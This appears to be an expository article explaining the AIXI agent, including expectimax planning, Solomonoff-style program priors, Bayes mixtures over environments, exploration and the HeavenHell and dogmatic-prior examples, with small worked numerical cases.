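# The AIXI Agent: Expectimax Planning over a Mixture of Environments

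## The setting: actions, percepts, histories and programs

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to collect reward in an unknown world. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system acts, receives numerical rewards, and tries to make their sum large. Most reinforcement learners need some assumption about their world, such as that it has a small set of states. AIXI assumes only that some computer program could generate the world's responses. It gives every such program a weight, larger for shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward under the weighted mixture. AIXI is uncomputable, which means that no computer can carry out the definition exactly, however much time and memory it has.

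### Origin and present use

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced the agent in a 2000 report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. There he called the agent AIξ and the reward "credit"; the later spelling AIXI writes out the Greek letter ξ (xi), which stands for the mixture. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) develops the theory over 300 pages. A shorter article, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, appeared as a technical report in 2003 and in a collection in 2007. The most recent full treatment is the textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), which adds the background mathematics and covers progress in the twenty years since the first book.

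Nobody runs AIXI itself, and Hutter describes it in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) as more a formal definition than an algorithm. He also reports that programs that approximate it have learned TicTacToe, Pac-Man and a simplified poker without being given the rules. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 mostly treat AIXI as a reference point. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from AIXI and replaces reward with other utility functions. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI first and then presents an agent with a different design. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat AIXI as the theoretical upper end of machine intelligence, which real systems can only approach.

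AIXI is often called a "gold standard" in this literature, and much of that praise comes from Hutter and his co-authors. The label rests on a fairly narrow claim, which Genewein and colleagues put as follows. No other agent earns a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, when simpler environments are given more weight. Another agent may well do better in a single given environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also accepts the label, because the class of candidate environments is about as general as possible, but adds that a badly chosen set of weights can keep AIXI from ever coming to act well. The theory also does not drive current engineering. Genewein and colleagues compare it to thermodynamics, which is not enough on its own to build an engine.

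### One cycle at a time

In the example of a hotel guest using an unfamiliar shower, the guest is the agent, and the shower, including its pipes and boiler, is the environment. In cycle t, the agent emits an action a_t, which here sets the lever to hot or cold. The environment then returns a percept e_t = (o_t, r_t). The observation o_t is whether the water feels warm or cold, and the reward r_t is 1 for warm and 0 for cold. Then cycle t+1 begins. For now, we leave aside where rewards come from in practice.

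Suppose the pipe is long and the boiler is unreliable. The water in cycle t depends on the lever's position in cycle t−1. If the lever was on "hot", the water is warm with probability 0.9, and if it was on "cold", the water is always cold. In the first cycle the water is cold whatever the guest does.

The history before cycle t, written h_<t, is the record a_1 e_1 … a_(t−1) e_(t−1). It has to include the actions. If two guests have each felt one burst of cold water, one with the lever at hot and the other with it at cold, only the first can expect warm water next. A policy π gives the next action for every possible history, or a probability π(a_t | h_<t) for each action if the agent randomizes. The history is the policy's only input, so the guest, who never sees the boiler, can learn about it only from the record.

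Hutter's article writes y for actions and x for percepts, which differs from the notation used here. It also assumes finitely many actions and percepts, rewards between 0 and some maximum, and a finite agent lifetime of m cycles. Some agents described later drop one or another of these assumptions.

### What an environment is, formally

An environment ν is a rule that assigns a probability to each percept sequence for each action sequence. The notation is ν(e_1…e_t || a_1…a_t), where the double bar means "if the agent's actions are". For the first two cycles of the shower, the rule fits in a small table.

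| Actions | Cold, then cold | Cold, then warm | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, hot | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| hot, cold | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| cold, hot | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cold, cold | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1, and the whole table adds up to 4. So ν is a family of probability distributions over percepts, one for each thing the agent might do, rather than a single distribution over actions and percepts together.

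The environments in this theory are all chronological: a percept may depend on earlier percepts and on actions already taken, and never on actions still to come. As a formula, for every choice of a_t,

Σ over e_t of ν(e_1…e_t || a_1…a_t) = ν(e_1…e_(t−1) || a_1…a_(t−1)).

The right-hand side does not contain a_t, so the action at step t cannot affect earlier percepts. In the table, the first burst of water is cold with probability 1 in all four rows, so the second action does not affect the first percept. A shower that ran warm now because the guest was going to turn the lever later would break this rule. Dividing the probability of a percept sequence by the probability of the same sequence without its last percept gives the chance of that last percept. After the history (hot, cold water) and any second action, the chance of warm water is 0.9/1 = 0.9.

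### Why actions are inputs

It may seem odd that ν assigns no probability to the actions. A spectator in the bathroom could after all form expectations about what the guest will do. But those expectations concern the guest, and the theory keeps them in π. The probability of a whole interaction is a product with one factor from each side for every cycle:

ν^π(h) = π(a_1) · ν(e_1 | a_1) · π(a_2 | a_1 e_1) · ν(e_2 | a_1 e_1 a_2) · …

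If the guest sets the lever by a fair coin toss in each cycle, the sequence "hot, cold water, hot, warm water" has probability 0.5 · 1 · 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.225. A guest who chose the lever positions with different probabilities would change the factors of 0.5, but not the 1 or the 0.9.

The separation matters most when the agent has to choose. To compare hot with cold, the agent needs the consequences of both, including those of the action it won't take. An ordinary joint distribution over actions and percepts may not provide them. If it gives probability zero to the guest choosing cold, the probability of warm water given cold is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A joint distribution can also mislead. If guests who like hot showers tend to book the rooms with better boilers, warm water will be correlated with the hot setting partly because of the boilers rather than the lever. With actions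 as inputs, ν gives the probability of warm water if the guest sets the lever to hot.

Learning becomes simpler too. When an agent compares two candidate environments, both products contain the same π factors, which cancel. Only the percepts, and not the agent's own choices, are therefore evidence about which environment it is in. But Hutter's original report already identifies the missing probabilities for actions as one reason guarantees for the agent are hard to prove. Some recent definitions instead let an agent predict its own actions.

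### Value

The value of a policy π in an environment ν after a history h_<t is the expected sum of the rewards still to come:

V^π_ν(h_<t) = expected r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_m.

The expectation is over percepts generated by ν and actions chosen by π. Suppose the guest's shower lasts m = 4 cycles. A policy that always keeps the lever at hot earns 0 in the first cycle and 0.9 on average in each of the other three, so its value at the start is 2.7. A second policy begins with hot, then chooses cold whenever the last water was warm and hot otherwise. Its expected rewards in the first three cycles are 0, 0.9 and 0.9. The water in the fourth cycle can be warm only if the lever was at hot in cycle 3, which happens only if the boiler failed in cycle 2. The expected reward in the fourth cycle is therefore 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09, and the policy's value is 1.89.

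Value depends on the history as well as the policy. If the guest sets the lever to cold in cycle 1 and then switches to always-hot, cycle 2 yields no reward, and the value from cycle 2 onward is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. It would be 2.7 if the lever had been at hot from the start.

Because of the delay in the pipe, the shower lever never affects the reward of the current cycle, so an agent that looked only at its next reward would have no reason to prefer hot to cold. Hutter makes the same point with chess, where the only reward comes at the end of a won game. An agent therefore has to plan over sums of rewards. Expectimax is the method for doing this when the agent knows its environment.

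### Programs as environments

AIXI needs a list of all the environments it might be in, and programs can supply one. Hutter models the agent and environment as two Turing machines. A Turing machine is the standard formal model of a computer, and consists of a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on tapes. Each machine's output tape is the other's input tape, and each also has a work tape that the other cannot read. In each cycle the agent writes a_t, the environment reads it and writes e_t, and the agent reads that. The environment must write e_t before a_(t+1) exists, so it is chronological by construction. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes AIXI's environment in the same terms. A program for a shower with a perfect boiler would be very short. It would store the lever position and, in the next cycle,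 print "warm, 1" if the lever was on hot and "cold, 0" otherwise. Chance is represented by weights on deterministic programs. Giving that program weight 0.9 and a program with a dead boiler weight 0.1 reproduces the table above exactly. Longer runs need more programs, one for each pattern of boiler failures.

A universal machine U is a fixed machine that can simulate any other. Given a program q and the agent's actions, it prints what the environment q would have returned, U(q, a_1…a_m) = e_1…e_m. There are many universal machines, just as there are many programming languages, and a program may be shorter on one than on another. This difference is bounded, because any universal machine can run programs written for another using an interpreter of fixed length. Theorists often conclude that the choice of U is irrelevant, but Genewein and colleagues think it may matter in practice.

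The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print it: K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }, where ℓ(p) is the length of program p. A string of one million zeros has low complexity because its program needs only the number 1,000,000, which takes about 29 bits by a standard bound, and a printing instruction of constant length. Most strings of a million random bits have no description shorter than themselves. The same measure applies to an environment once it is encoded as a program. K is incomputable. One can approach K(x) from above by finding shorter programs for x, but no general procedure can determine when the shortest has been found.

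A program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the probability of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular 10-bit program, for example, has probability 2^(−10), or 1 in 1,024. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 13-bit program gets an eighth of the weight of a 10-bit program. If no valid program is the beginning of another, the weights sum to at most 1 and can serve as prior probabilities, which favour simpler hypotheses but give every hypothesis some weight.

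### Prediction without action

Ray Solomonoff put these pieces together in the 1960s for an agent that only watches. His predictor gives a string x the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ over programs p whose output starts with x of 2^(−ℓ(p)).

Suppose just three programs print strings starting 0101. Two of them, with 5 and 8 bits, continue with 0, and the third, with 7 bits, continues with 1. Their weights are 8/256, 1/256 and 2/256, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 9/11, about 0.82. If a 1 comes, the first two programs are permanently ruled out. Hutter shows that if some program generates the sequence, the squared shortfalls (1 − probability given to the bit that came)², added up over all time, stay below ½ · ln 2 · K, where K is the complexity of the whole sequence. For a sequence with a 100-bit program, this bound is about 35, so the predictor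 must eventually become nearly certain of each next bit.

This is the passive case, in which the agent's actions do not affect what it predicts. Hutter's course slides for *Universal Artificial Intelligence* illustrate it with the choice between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella has a loss of 0.1 in sun and 0.3 in rain, and the sunglasses have a loss of 0 in sun and 1 in rain, so the umbrella is better when the chance of rain exceeds 1/8. A good forecast is enough to make this choice, and each day can be treated separately because carrying an umbrella does not change tomorrow's weather. Setting the lever in the shower, by contrast, does change the next percept. AIXI gives Solomonoff's predictor actions as inputs and uses it to plan.

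The following sections introduce one agent at a time, changing one component at each step. The first agent knows its environment, the next is unsure which of a few environments it is in, and AIXI is unsure which of all the computable environments it is in. Later sections change, in turn, the lifetime, the discount, the range and source of reward, the environment class and the planning method.

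## An agent that knows its environment

A hotel guest who has had the same room for years would know the shower thoroughly, including the delay in the pipe and the one-in-ten chance that the boiler fails. The guest can't foresee each burst of water but can work out its probability after any history. Hutter calls the optimal agent for this situation AIμ, where μ is the true environment. AIμ already knows μ, so it only has to plan. It follows the policy with the highest expected total reward r_1 + … + r_m in μ.

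Planning is easiest when the environment is deterministic. Each action sequence then leads to exactly one percept sequence, so the agent can add up the rewards for every possible list of m actions and choose the list with the highest total. With two lever positions and four cycles, there are only 16 lists. Hutter attributes this ease to the unrealistic assumption that the world is deterministic and completely known. When percepts are random, a fixed list of actions is no longer good enough, because the best second action may depend on the first percept.

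The total reward is then random too, so the agent needs a way to rank gambles. AIμ ranks them by their average total reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of agents of this kind, justifies using the average with a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. According to the theorem, anyone whose preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility. The theorem doesn't specify this utility. Using the plain sum of rewards, as AIμ does, is a further assumption, which makes a certain reward of 1 exactly as good as an even chance of 2 or nothing.

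### Working backwards from the last cycle

Let V*(h_<t) be the highest value that any policy can reach from the history h_<t onward. No rewards remain after cycle m, so V* is 0 there. For earlier cycles, the agent computes V* from the values one cycle later. It first considers a single action a_t and averages over the percepts that may follow:

V*(h_<t a_t) = Σ over e_t of μ(e_t | h_<t a_t) · [r_t + V*(h_<t a_t e_t)].

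It then takes the best action:

V*(h_<t) = max over a_t of V*(h_<t a_t).

The reward r_t is inside the sum because it depends on the percept e_t. In cycle t, AIμ takes an action that attains the maximum.

In the four-cycle shower, the lever position in cycle 4 has no effect on any reward. The value just before cycle 4 is therefore 0.9 if the lever was at hot in cycle 3, and 0 if it was at cold. In each of cycles 3, 2 and 1, setting the lever to hot adds 0.9 to the rewards still to come. The value at the start is 2.7, which is what the always-hot policy earned in the previous section, so no policy can beat always-hot. Hot and cold tie in cycle 4. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) lets the agent break such ties arbitrarily, while Hutter suggests taking the first action in alphabetical order if a definite rule is wanted.

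The method's name, expectimax, comes from its alternating expectations and maxima. It resembles minimax, in which a game-playing program assumes that its opponent will always choose the reply worst for the program. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes expectimax as the natural adaptation of minimax to environments that involve chance. Expectimax is much older than AIXI. According to Hutter's 2000 report, it appears as a special case in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book.

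### A tree with two cycles

An angler has time for two casts before dark and can aim each at a shallow pool or a deep pool. Each fish gives a reward of 1, and the only percepts are "fish" and "nothing". The angler knows the stream well. A first cast into the shallow pool catches a fish with probability 0.6 but frightens the others. A first cast into the deep pool catches one with probability 0.5 and also helps show where the fish are feeding. The table gives the probability of catching a fish on the second cast after each possible first cycle.

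| First cast | Percept | Probability | Second cast: shallow | Second cast: deep | Better of the two | First reward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shallow | fish | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| shallow | nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| deep | fish | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| deep | nothing | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The problem can be drawn as a tree whose root has two branches, one for each pool. Each branch splits into "fish" and "nothing", which gives the four histories in the rows of the table. Each history then branches into the two possible second casts, giving eight nodes that hold the numbers in the fourth and fifth columns. Each of these nodes splits again into "fish" and "nothing", giving 16 leaves. Each leaf holds the total catch, which is 2 at four leaves, 1 at eight and 0 at four.

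The angler computes from the leaves back to the root. The better second cast is worth 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7 in the four histories. Adding the first reward and averaging gives 0.6 · 1.5 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 1.06 for starting in the shallow pool, and 0.5 · 1.9 + 0.5 · 0.7 = 1.30 for starting in the deep one. The root's value is therefore 1.30, and AIμ casts into the deep pool first, although the shallow pool offers a better chance of an immediate fish. An Alignment Forum post, *intuitive explanation of aixi*, works through a similar tree in which the best second step is worth −1 in one of the four histories. The agent still takes that step because it can only choose among the available actions.

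Each further cycle multiplies the number of leaves by |A|·|E|, the number of actions times the number of percepts, so a horizon of h cycles has (|A|·|E|)^h leaves. Ten casts would give 4^10 leaves, a little over a million, and thirty casts would give more than 10^18. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, call the running time of a direct computation unacceptable for all but tiny horizons, and sample parts of the tree instead. Hutter has far larger agents in mind than the angler, with percepts like the images from a video camera and about 2^16 bits of action and percept in each cycle. That gives about 2^65536 branches for a single cycle, and the agent's lifetime is perhaps 2^32 cycles. Expectimax defines the best action for such an agent, but no computer could find it by searching the whole tree.

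### The unrolled form and the order of its parts

Substituting the recursion into itself until the last cycle gives AIμ's action in one line:

a_t = argmax_(a_t) Σ_(e_t) max_(a_(t+1)) Σ_(e_(t+1)) … max_(a_m) Σ_(e_m) (r_t + … + r_m) · μ(e_t…e_m | h_<t, a_t…a_m).

Here argmax means the action at which the maximum occurs. The last factor is the probability of a sequence of future percepts given the history and a sequence of future actions. It is the product of the one-cycle probabilities in the recursion.

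The recursion adds each reward as it arrives, while the unrolled form adds all of them at the end. Converting the first to the second requires moving r_t inside the later maxima and sums. This doesn't change the value as long as the probabilities in each sum add up to 1, because averaging a constant then gives the constant back. Moving r_t inside a sum whose probabilities added up to only 0.9 would shrink it by a tenth. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that the two forms agree for AIμ, since μ is by convention a genuine probability measure. Li (2013), in *Leibniz, Digital Philosophy and UAI*, unrolls the recursion step by step and warns that the forms may differ when probabilities can sum to less than 1, as they can in AIXI's mixture.

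The maxima and sums have to alternate in the order in which actions and percepts occur. Suppose the environment shows the agent a fair coin in cycle 1 and pays a reward of 1 in cycle 2 if the agent names the side it saw. The action in cycle 1 has no effect, so only one sum and one maximum matter. In the correct order, the agent considers each side of the coin and then picks the best name for it:

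½ · max(1, 0) + ½ · max(0, 1) = 1.

If the maximum over the second action comes before the sum over the coin, the agent has to settle on "heads" or "tails" before seeing anything:

max(½ · 1 + ½ · 0, ½ · 0 + ½ · 1) = ½.

The second calculation is correct for an agent that must choose all its actions in advance, but AIμ observes the coin before it has to answer. The opposite mistake makes the value too high. If the agent had to name the coin in cycle 1, before the environment showed it, the true value would be ½. Placing the sum before the maximum would give 1, as if the agent could see the coin before answering.

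A wrong order can also change what the agent does now. An angler who had to fix both casts in advance would expect 1.02 fish from "shallow, deep", 1.00 from either list that starts in the deep pool, and 0.88 from "shallow, shallow", so this angler would start in the shallow pool. The deep pool is the better first choice only when the calculation lets the angler choose the second cast after seeing the result of the first.

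### Choosing a whole policy at once

Hutter gives a second definition of AIμ without any alternation, which he calls the functional form. It treats chance as uncertainty about which deterministic environment the agent faces. Each deterministic environment q has a probability μ(q) and returns a fixed percept sequence for every action sequence. Write R_t(π, q) for the total reward that policy π collects in q from cycle t to cycle m. The value of π after the history h_<t is then

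V^π_μ(h_<t) = [Σ over q of μ(q) · R_t(π, q)] / [Σ over q of μ(q)],

where both sums include only the environments that would have produced the percepts in h_<t in response to the actions in h_<t. The agent picks the policy with the highest value and carries out that policy's next action.

In the coin example there are two deterministic environments with probability ½ each, one showing heads and one showing tails. A policy can make its second action any function of the side shown, so there are four possibilities. "Always heads" and "always tails" are each worth ½, naming the side shown is worth 1, and naming the other side is worth 0. The maximum is 1, the same as in the alternating form. Unlike a fixed list of actions, a policy specifies how to respond to percepts, so the agent can commit to one in advance without losing value.

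The previous section built the unreliable shower out of weighted deterministic programs, and the angler's stream works the same way. Suppose someone rolls all the dice before the angler arrives, including those for casts the angler will never make. The result is a deterministic stream that the angler doesn't know. With two casts there are 64 such streams: four ways to settle what each first cast would bring, times 16 ways to settle what would follow each of the four pairs of casts. Their probabilities have to reproduce the table, which they do if, for every action and percept sequence,

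μ(e_1…e_k || a_1…a_k) = Σ of μ(q) over all q that answer a_1…a_k with e_1…e_k.

*Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) proves a related result for partially observable Markov decision processes, which are environments whose hidden state the agent can infer only from its observations. For any finite number of turns, each such environment is equivalent to a deterministic one, so no actions or observations would let an agent tell the two apart. Hutter's 2000 report notes that μ(q) can describe either real chance or the agent's partial information about a deterministic world. The calculation is the same in both cases, and the next agent, which is unsure of its environment, relies on this.

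Hutter's equivalence theorem holds that, when the two kinds of probability match in this way, the functional form and expectimax choose the same actions. The main step of the proof exchanges a maximum with a sum. For any function g of a percept and an action,

max over rules f of Σ over e of g(e, f(e)) = Σ over e of max over a of g(e, a).

A rule f may choose a different action for each percept, so the best rule takes the best action after each one. For example, after a first cast into the deep pool, the angler has four possible rules for the second cast. Always choosing the shallow pool gives 1.00, as does always choosing the deep one. Going deep after a fish and shallow after nothing gives 1.30, the same value as the tree, and the reverse gives 0.70. Hutter's 2000 report contains the full proof only for an agent with two cycles left, because the notation becomes messy, and Li gives a general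 version that repeats the exchange cycle by cycle.

The functional form is shorter to state but would be much harder to compute directly. With two actions and two percepts, an agent with ten cycles left would have to compare 2^1023 rules, while the expectimax tree has about a million leaves. Hutter uses expectimax for most explicit calculations and the functional form for theoretical work, including a version of AIXI with limited computing time.

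### Chess and the one-cycle horizon

In Hutter's chess example, the environment is a series of games, each cycle is one move, and each game won without an illegal move ends with a reward of 1. An agent with a horizon of one cycle has the same problem here as with the shower lever. In a game it could win on move 40, every earlier move that doesn't win immediately has an expected reward of 0, so the agent has no basis for choosing among them. This includes illegal moves, because the penalty arrives only at the end of the game.

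Hutter expects this agent to play very badly even with more frequent rewards, for instance for the pieces it has on the board. It would take a pawn now even if the capture let its opponent force checkmate two moves later. The angler faces the same problem on a small scale. With a one-cycle horizon, the angler chooses the shallow pool and has an expected catch of at most 1.06 instead of 1.30.

An agent that maximizes all future rewards tries to win as many games as it can, as quickly as it can. Hutter notes that a horizon much longer than a typical game gives the same performance, and that if the games are independent and occupy fixed blocks of at most l cycles, any horizon of l cycles or more leads to exactly the same moves. The expected reward from later games is then the same whatever the agent does in the current one, so it adds an equal amount to the value of every move. This argument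 requires fixed blocks, because if the next game starts as soon as the current one ends, a quick win leaves time for more games, and the choice of move can depend on how many cycles remain.

In chess, AIμ knows the rules and the probability of every reply its opponent could make in every position, because those replies are part of the percepts that μ describes. If the opponent plays perfect minimax chess, AIμ's strategy also reduces to minimax, as Hutter notes in his 2000 report. Against a weaker opponent, the two strategies can differ. AIμ will set a risky trap if it knows that this opponent falls for it often enough, while a minimax player assumes that the opponent will see it.

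### Finite sets of actions and percepts

Hutter's assumption of finitely many actions guarantees that a best one exists. Suppose the agent could name any whole number n from 1 upward and receive a reward of 1 − 1/n. It could get a reward as close to 1 as it liked, but the next number would always earn more. The maximum in the recursion would not exist, and the agent could at most choose an action that was nearly best.

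If the set of percepts is finite, the averages always exist. Suppose instead that one action led to percept number n with probability 1/2^n and a reward of 2^n. Each percept would contribute 1 to the expected reward, so the total would be infinite. A second action that paid one unit more after every percept would also have infinite expected reward, so the agent could not tell that it was better. This can't happen with a finite set of percepts, because each percept includes its reward and so there is a largest reward. Bounded rewards would also be enough, even with infinitely many percepts, and later sections discuss where that bound should lie.

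If the lifetime is also finite, the whole tree is finite, and Hutter concludes that AIμ is computable whenever μ is. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* instead uses an infinite lifetime and discounts with a finite sum. With finite action and percept sets and bounded rewards, an optimal policy still exists in every environment it considers. Computing one exactly can be harder, partly because a program that can only approximate two actions' values ever more closely may never be able to confirm that they are equal. For a discounted AIμ, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that a program can compute a policy within any fixed margin of the best. For an exactly optimal policy, it shows only that a program can reach the right answers by revising its output, without being able to detect when it has made the last revision.

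### What AIμ assumes

Hutter writes that there is nothing remarkable about AIμ. It is ordinary sequential decision theory, the study of how to choose a series of actions under uncertainty, in a form that suits what comes later. Its one unusual feature is that it uses complete histories instead of states. A standard planner works with a current state that contains everything relevant to the future, such as the position on a board. AIμ conditions on the full history, so it does not require that the environment have such a state, that the agent can observe it, or that the rules stay the same over time. The drawback, which a later section examines, is that the agent never encounters the same history twice, whereas a standard planner can return to the same state.

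AIμ is optimal because it is defined as the policy with the highest expected reward. The agent needs the correct probability of every percept after every history, including histories it will never reach, and enough computing power to go through the tree. Hutter points out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not solve driving a car or surviving in nature. Nobody can write down μ for a city street the way they can write down the rules of chess. Hutter proposes keeping the expectimax formula and replacing μ with a weighted mixture of candidate environments.

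## An agent that is unsure between several environments

Suppose a guest on the first morning in a new hotel knows only that it has both good and worn boilers. A good boiler gives warm water with probability 0.9 when the lever was at hot, and a worn one with probability 0.5. The guest can't plan as AIμ does without knowing which kind of boiler supplies the room. Hutter's agent for this situation, AIξ, plans in a weighted mixture of the two possible environments.

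### The mixture and its weights

Let M be a class of environments, either finite or small enough to fit in an infinite numbered list. Each environment ν in M has a weight w_ν > 0, and the weights sum to 1. The mixture is

ξ(e_1…e_k || a_1…a_k) = Σ over ν in M of w_ν · ν(e_1…e_k || a_1…a_k).

In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter interpreted w_ν as the prior degree of belief that ν is the true environment, and assumed that the true environment is in M.

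The mixture is itself an environment because every ν is chronological, so summing over the last percept removes the last action from each term and therefore from the whole sum. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) state this as a proposition in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, which lets them run their planning algorithm on a mixture without changing it. Replacing μ with ξ in expectimax gives the Bayes-optimal agent for the class M and the weights w_ν. Here AIξ means any such agent, although Hutter's 2007 article uses that name only for the mixture over all programs and writes AIζ for the general case.

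The only new element is the way ξ's predictions change with experience. Dividing the mixture's probability for a percept sequence by its probability for the same sequence without the last percept gives

ξ(e_t | h_<t a_t) = Σ over ν of w_ν(h_<t) · ν(e_t | h_<t a_t),

where w_ν(h_<t) = w_ν · ν(e_1…e_(t−1) || a_1…a_(t−1)) / ξ(e_1…e_(t−1) || a_1…a_(t−1)).

The posterior weight w_ν(h_<t) is the prior weight multiplied by the probability of the percepts so far under ν and divided by their probability under the mixture. If the guest gives the two boilers equal weight, sets the lever to hot and gets warm water in the next cycle, the weight of the good boiler rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25), about 0.64. The probability of warm water after another cycle at hot rises from 0.70 to about 0.76. Cold water would have lowered the good boiler's weight to about 0.17. If the guest keeps the lever at cold, either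 boiler gives cold water and the weights stay at 0.5, so the agent's actions determine what it can learn.

### Exploration without an exploration rule

In a second example, a machine has two buttons, A and B. Pressing A always gives a reward of 0.6. Pressing B always gives a reward of 1 in environment ν1, which has weight 0.4, and 0 in environment ν2, which has weight 0.6. The expected reward of pressing B once is 0.4, less than A's 0.6, so an agent that considered only its next reward would press A forever. The table shows the calculation for a lifetime of three cycles.

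| First action | First reward | Probability under ξ | Weight of ν1 afterwards | Best later actions | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | A, A | 1.8 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | B, B | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | A, A | 1.2 |

With a lifetime of three cycles, starting with B is worth 0.4 · 3 + 0.6 · 1.2 = 1.92 and starting with A is worth 1.8, so AIξ presses B. With a lifetime of two cycles, B is worth 0.4 · 2 + 0.6 · 0.6 = 1.16 and A is worth 1.2, so AIξ presses A. In general, for a lifetime of m cycles, starting with B is worth 0.76m − 0.36 and always pressing A is worth 0.6m, so trying B is worthwhile when m is at least 3. Delaying B doesn't help, because A gives the same reward in both environments. The agent would learn nothing from pressing A first and would have fewer cycles left to use what it learns from B.

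AIξ has no rule for exploring, unlike many learning agents. The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, for example, chooses a random action with a fixed probability in every cycle. AIξ presses B because its expectimax tree includes its own future posterior weights. Each branch is a possible history, and the agent calculates the best response to that history using the weights it would then have. It therefore values learning in terms of expected reward and can compare it with other rewards. According to Veness and colleagues, the planner recommends an information-gathering action only if reducing uncertainty would lead to a higher expected reward.

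The decision also depends on the prior. If ν1 has weight p, B is the better first action when p > 0.6/(0.4m + 0.6). This threshold is 1/3 for a lifetime of three cycles, 0.13 for ten and about 0.015 for a hundred. With p = 0.01, the agent tries B only if its lifetime is at least 149 cycles.

### The cost of not knowing

The value of a fixed policy in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments:

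V^π_ξ = Σ over ν of w_ν · V^π_ν.

This holds because V^π_ξ is a sum over percept sequences, in which each term is a total reward times a probability under ξ. Replacing that probability with Σ w_ν · ν(…) and swapping the two sums gives the weighted sum of the values V^π_ν. In the three-cycle example, the policy "press B, then continue with whichever button is better" earns 3 in ν1 and 1.2 in ν2, and the weighted average is again 1.92. After a history, the same equation holds with the posterior weights.

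The optimal value behaves differently. Let π_ξ be AIξ's policy. By linearity, its value in the mixture is Σ w_ν · V^(π_ξ)_ν, and in each ν it earns at most the optimal value V*_ν. Therefore

V*_ξ ≤ Σ over ν of w_ν · V*_ν.

An agent that knew its environment would earn 3 in ν1 and 1.8 in ν2, or 0.4 · 3 + 0.6 · 1.8 = 2.28 on average. AIξ gets 1.92. The difference is 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.36, the probability of ν2 times the reward the agent loses there by pressing B once. If ν1 has weight p, the optimal value in ξ is the larger of 1.8 and 1.2 + 1.8p, which is constant up to p = 1/3 and then rises. The informed agent's average is 1.8 + 1.2p. The two values are equal only at p = 0 and p = 1, where AIξ is also certain of its environment.

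Linearity also gives a quick proof that AIξ is Pareto optimal, meaning that no policy does at least as well in every environment of M and better in at least one. Since the weights are all positive, such a policy would have a higher value in ξ than π_ξ, but π_ξ already has the highest. Hutter proves a stronger version, in which another policy's weighted gains over AIξ can't exceed its weighted losses. For example, always pressing A gains 0.6 in ν2 compared with AIξ and loses 1.2 in ν1. After weighting, the gain is 0.36 and the loss is 0.48.

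Pareto optimality is still a weak reason to choose a policy. Always-A is Pareto optimal too, because it is the only way to earn the full 1.8 in ν2. The stronger version is only as good as the weights it uses.

### Heaven and Hell

The agent loses at most 0.6 by trying B, and it can then go back to A. In an example from Hutter's 2000 report, which his 2007 article calls HeavenHell, the agent cannot undo its first choice. There are two environments, μ_0 and μ_1, and two actions, 0 and 1. In μ_0, an agent whose first action is 0 receives a reward of 1 in every cycle, and an agent whose first action is 1 receives 0 in every cycle. In μ_1, these rewards are swapped. Later actions have no effect.

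An agent that knows its environment earns m. Any fixed first action earns m in one environment and nothing in the other, while choosing the first action by coin toss earns m/2 on average in both. AIξ chooses the action that suits the environment with the larger weight, so with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 its value is 0.51m. The first reward reveals the environment, but by then the agent can no longer use this knowledge. A longer lifetime increases the reward at stake but doesn't help the agent choose, so its choice depends only on the prior weights.

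Hutter concludes that no single agent can come close to the optimum in both environments, so we can't demand this of AIXI. He argues that the Bayes-optimal agent is not to blame for failing at a task that no policy can solve. This seems fair for HeavenHell, where the two environments are mirror images and nothing favours either first action. The argument is less reassuring when the agent's prior includes a trap that the true environment doesn't have.

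Suppose that in the second environment of the button example, pressing B gives reward 0 and also makes every later reward 0. The expected total reward for starting with B is now 0.4m, against 0.6m for A. Pressing A doesn't change the weights, so AIξ never presses B, however long its lifetime. If the agent is in ν1, it gives up 0.4 in every cycle to avoid a trap that doesn't exist there. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* turns this into a general construction, the dogmatic prior. It gives a large weight to an environment that copies the rest of the mixture as long as the agent follows some chosen policy, and gives reward 0 forever after any deviation. An agent that follows the policy never sees evidence against this environment. The chosen policy must yield some reward, though, and the less it yields, the larger the trap's weight has to be. If A gave only 0.1, the weight would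 have to be above 0.9.

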